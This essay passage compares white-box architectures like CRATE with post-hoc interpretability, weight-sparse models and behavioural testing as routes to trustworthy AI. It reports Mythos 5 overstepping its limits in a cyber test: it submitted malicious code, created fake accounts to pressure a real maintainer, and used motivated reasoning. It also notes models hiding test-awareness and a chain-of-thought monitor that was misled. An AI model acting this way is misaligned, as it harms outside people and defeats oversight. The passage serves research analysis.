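A sparse autoencoder adds sparsity to a black-box model that has already been trained. It learns to split the model's activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Bai and Ma trained autoencoders on their GPT-2 models with one to three layers. On the top-and-random measure, the three-layer GPT-2 with autoencoders scored about 6.4, compared with 9.1 for CRATE without them. On Anthropic's version of the measure, GPT-2 with autoencoders scored better than CRATE, though its lead shrank in later layers.

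Bai and Ma then trained autoencoders on CRATE too. On Anthropic's version, CRATE's average score over the three small models rose from 11.1 to 16.9. GPT-2 gained more, which they take as a sign that CRATE's own representation was already closer to the best possible. But the difference is small, and a gain of nearly six points means that a post-hoc tool could still improve considerably on the built-in sparse code. On top-and-random, the autoencoders lowered CRATE's score.

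CRATE has a clearer advantage when someone wants to change a model's behaviour by switching a feature on. An autoencoder reproduces the original activations only approximately, so any change made through it also introduces errors. CRATE's code is part of the model's own computation, so changing it doesn't introduce these errors. The same is true of GPT-2's original neurons, but those are harder to read. CRATE also doesn't need a separately trained autoencoder, which took Bai and Ma a day to train on one A100 chip for a single GPT-2 layer with 3,072 neurons.

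### Robustness and safety

Bai and Ma write that a thorough safety audit would require understanding every neuron in a model, and by their own scores, CRATE falls far short of that.

Ma's 2022 paper attributed catastrophic forgetting and failures on adversarial inputs to black-box design. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Bai and Ma tested whether their white-box models do better on either problem. They also did not test honesty, resistance to misuse or behaviour under pressure. Such tests would hardly be possible with these models, because an image classifier makes no statements that could be honest or dishonest, and a small model trained only to continue text does not reliably follow instructions.

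Ma's proposal combines white-box networks with a closed loop, but Yu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers had demonstrated the loop only with black-box networks such as ResNet. They thought a loop with a white-box encoder and decoder had become possible, but left it for future work.

Yu and colleagues noted public anxiety about models such as GPT-4, and argued from their analysis of CRATE that such models probably do nothing beyond mechanical compression and interpolation. Their experiments do not support this, because they measured compression in CRATE models with at most 78 million parameters, whose layers differ from those of a standard transformer. Even if GPT-4's layers do compress their input, that would not show what the whole model can do or whether it is safe.

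## White-box design compared with other routes to trustworthy AI

Most researchers who want to understand AI systems study models that companies have already trained, without changing their architecture, mainly because those are the models people use. Researchers can't learn what happens inside a chatbot that a hospital has just bought by studying CRATE, no matter how readable CRATE becomes.

### Taking trained models apart

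Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the features that a trained network has learned and the computations that connect them. Studying neurons one at a time works poorly because many respond to unrelated things. An article from the business school Chicago Booth describes neurons that activate for both legal contracts and medieval history. The usual explanation, superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them.

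Sparse autoencoders, which Bai and Ma compared with CRATE, are meant to undo this mixing. If *x* is the list of numbers that one layer produces for a token, the encoder turns *x* into a much longer list *z*, and the decoder rebuilds *x* as D*z*, a weighted sum of the columns of a matrix D. A common training method adjusts both to minimise

‖*x* − D*z*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute values of the entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero. Each column of D is a candidate feature, and researchers name it by looking at the text that makes the corresponding entry in *z* large. CRATE's sparsifying block works on nearly the same problem.

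Circuit tracing shows how the features influence one another. Researchers train a transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder, to predict a layer's output from its input through sparse features, then replace the layer with it. For each prompt, they hold the attention weights fixed so that they can calculate each feature's direct influence on later features with simple arithmetic. They graph the strongest influences and check the graph by suppressing features in the original model. If the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might run from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, credit this method with finding circuits in production models. They add that it doesn't fully explain where attention goes, and that it needs a separate analysis of each prompt to give clean circuits.

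Post-hoc tools have found things that a model's output did not show. *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that interpretability tools were used on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. They indicated that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, the model suspected it was being tested without writing this in its scratchpad.

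The weakness of this approach is that the features may come from the tool rather than the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. On activations from real models, autoencoders with partly random settings scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and came close on the other two measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that two training runs of the same autoencoder from different random starts share only about 30% of their features.

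These results help Ma's case, since CRATE's neurons are at least part of the model's computation. They also cast some doubt on it, because CRATE's readability scores were automated too, and automated scoring barely distinguished trained autoencoders from partly random ones.

### Other models built to be readable

The best-known argument for building readable models comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. For decisions such as bail and parole, she wanted models that people can understand directly, and she disputed the assumption that such models must be less accurate.

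Her argument is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as a defendant's age and past offences, where a short list of rules may be enough. CRATE would not meet her standard, because nobody can follow one of its decisions by hand.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took a different approach to language models, keeping a standard transformer but forcing most of its weights (the parameters that connect one part to another) to be zero. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, so a person can trace them.

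They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 small tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do it when every other part was fixed at its average activation. At equal overall prediction error, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One part detects that a quotation mark has occurred, another records which type it was, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

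Gao and colleagues' most impressive result is a prediction about a task in which the model must close either one square bracket or two. They found that the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. This average shrinks as text accumulates, so they reasoned that in a long enough nested list, the model would close only one bracket when it should close two. It did, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary transformers of similar ability. Understanding the mechanism let the researchers predict how the model would behave on inputs they had not tried, and CRATE's experiments include no comparable prediction.

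Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to reach the frontier. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took about a researcher-day. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. CRATE loses far less performance than these sparse models, but its gain in readability is also smaller and harder to interpret.

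### Testing behaviour

*Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while the ability to run a model at will is both. It uses examples of machines people trust without understanding them. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients check their pulse for a while after getting a pacemaker and then learn to trust it.

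In Shen's account, trusting a model means predicting that it will meet a stated requirement, or "contract". Evidence for this prediction comes from "behavior certificates", which include test results on unfamiliar data. Someone with plenty of examples of the intended use can estimate the failure rate directly, but otherwise has to infer it from other evidence. Shen grants that interpretability can be useful in the second case, because it may require less data and can help when the contract is vague. But a weak transparent model can deserve less trust than a strong opaque one, so CRATE's transparency is not enough to show that it is more trustworthy.

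Tests cover only the cases somebody tried. If a model passes 300 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that handles a million tasks a day would have 10,000 failures a day. The estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use.

Pre-release tests may not anticipate how a model will fail. Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. The company's pre-release testing had not anticipated these cases, and had never included an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no intended solution within its scope. This failure doesn't refute Shen's claim, which concerns the kind of access an evaluator needs, but it shows that having that access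 doesn't guarantee adequate testing.

### From transparency to trust

Understanding a system justifies trusting it only if what we find is acceptable. A computer virus with clear, well-commented source code is about as transparent as software gets, but it is still unsafe to run.

The goals a model learns depend on its data and on the behaviour that training rewards. A compact code can serve harmful goals as well as harmless ones, so knowing CRATE's objective isn't enough to judge whether a trained model is acceptable.

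In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

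The model had written that the maintainer was a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this belief explained the attack. They restarted the model from just before the malicious submission, after editing the summary of earlier work that it would continue from. Their edits, up to 16 at a time, indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. A simulator supplied all the responses, so nothing reached the internet.

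When asked after about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 edits in place, it still continued the attack in every sample. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped the attack in 22 of 25 samples.

The model often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers to that question, it cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. All the invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning".

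Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer. Claude Opus 5.5 never did in 300 runs, but the newer Anthropic models also identified the scenarios as alignment tests far more often. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real.

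### What a white box would have revealed

If Mythos 5 had been an equally capable CRATE model trained in the same way, its designers would have known that each layer was meant to compress the tokens and then sparsify them. But that description would apply equally to a run in which the model attacked and a run in which it stopped.

Readable features could have helped answer a narrower question. If one pattern reliably represented "this person is real", investigators could have checked whether it was active while the model wrote the opposite. Anthropic tried something similar with post-hoc tools on one of its own incidents, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. The tools gave only weak evidence that the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state reflected. Cleaner features might have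 given a firmer answer, but CRATE's neurons are not yet readable enough for this.

Even a firm answer would not have explained the attack. Mythos 5 could already write that a real person would suffer, and it attacked anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the task continue, though they had no access to the details of training. Anthropic, which had access, found no single cause, but it found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning. The researchers' suspicion and Anthropic's result both suggest that training matters, and a white-box network would also have to be trained.

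The evidence in this case came mainly from the model's behaviour and its written reasoning, or chain of thought. Järviniemi and colleagues call the chain of thought crucial to understanding the incident but warn that they have no clear way to verify it. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which reads this reasoning, would have missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led it to treat the model's environment as simulated. An independent view of a model's internal state would therefore be valuable, whichever method supplied it.

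### The best reply on Ma's side

The following reply is reconstructed from Ma's principles and is not a report of his views. An auditor of an ordinary transformer has to guess which directions matter, then train an autoencoder that may find different ones if trained again. In CRATE, the derivation identifies the candidates in advance as the subspaces in the attention step and the patterns in the dictionary. Engineers would still have to find out what these encode, but they would have fewer places to look.

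Known structure could also support proofs. Shen's behavior certificates include theoretical proofs that link architecture to behavior, and a proof can cover infinitely many inputs, while a test covers only one. For example, projecting a vector onto perpendicular directions never makes it longer. A designer who kept the directions perpendicular throughout training could use this fact to limit how far a small, malicious change to the input spreads through part of the network. CRATE as built would need more work, because its training does not force the directions in its matrices to be perpendicular.

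This seems to me the strongest argument for the programme. It applies most directly to adversarial inputs, which Ma has complained about since 2022, and helps much less with the AISI case. A proof needs an exact statement of what must be proved, and nobody has a formula that defines "does not attack people outside the exercise" in terms of a network's numbers.

A defender might instead appeal to self-consistency and say that Mythos 5 failed because it did not correct a false belief, but a more accurate picture of the world would not have been enough. Anthropic's PyPI investigation gives the defence some support. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its actions. A system that kept comparing its predictions with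 its observations might have noticed the mismatch. But the attacks continued even when AISI's edits changed what the model said about the maintainer.

### The cost of changing architecture

To adopt Ma's approach, developers would have to replace their models' architecture and retrain them. Bryon Aragam, a Chicago Booth researcher who also works on building interpretability into models, doesn't want to "go back to the drawing board and retrain for many months and many years". Instead, he and his co-authors attach a small module to an existing model. The module translates some of what the model has learned into a few controls that people can recognise and adjust.

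Gao and colleagues tried another compromise, training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string and carried the change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. Ma's group could try using CRATE in the same way, as a readable counterpart to a model that developers already have. This would give up the ideal of a system designed from first principles, but companies could keep their best models instead of replacing them with one that nobody has tested at anything near the same scale.

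People may also be losing control over the choice of architecture. In a June 2026 editorial in *Science*, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL warned that AI systems increasingly design and optimise other AI systems. In *《科学》：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解*, 刘 (2026) summarises their argument that this work takes place in counterintuitive, high-dimensional spaces that people cannot follow, so performance improves while the reasons stay obscure. Horvitz and West think AI can still remain understandable if developers prioritise human understanding over capability.

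Automated design makes Ma's complaint about trial and error more pressing, because machines can run trials much faster than people. If developers score the results on performance alone, they will reject a readable layer whenever an unreadable one performs even slightly better. They could instead require the automated designer to derive every layer from a stated objective and prove each step, but they would then have to accept any resulting loss in performance.
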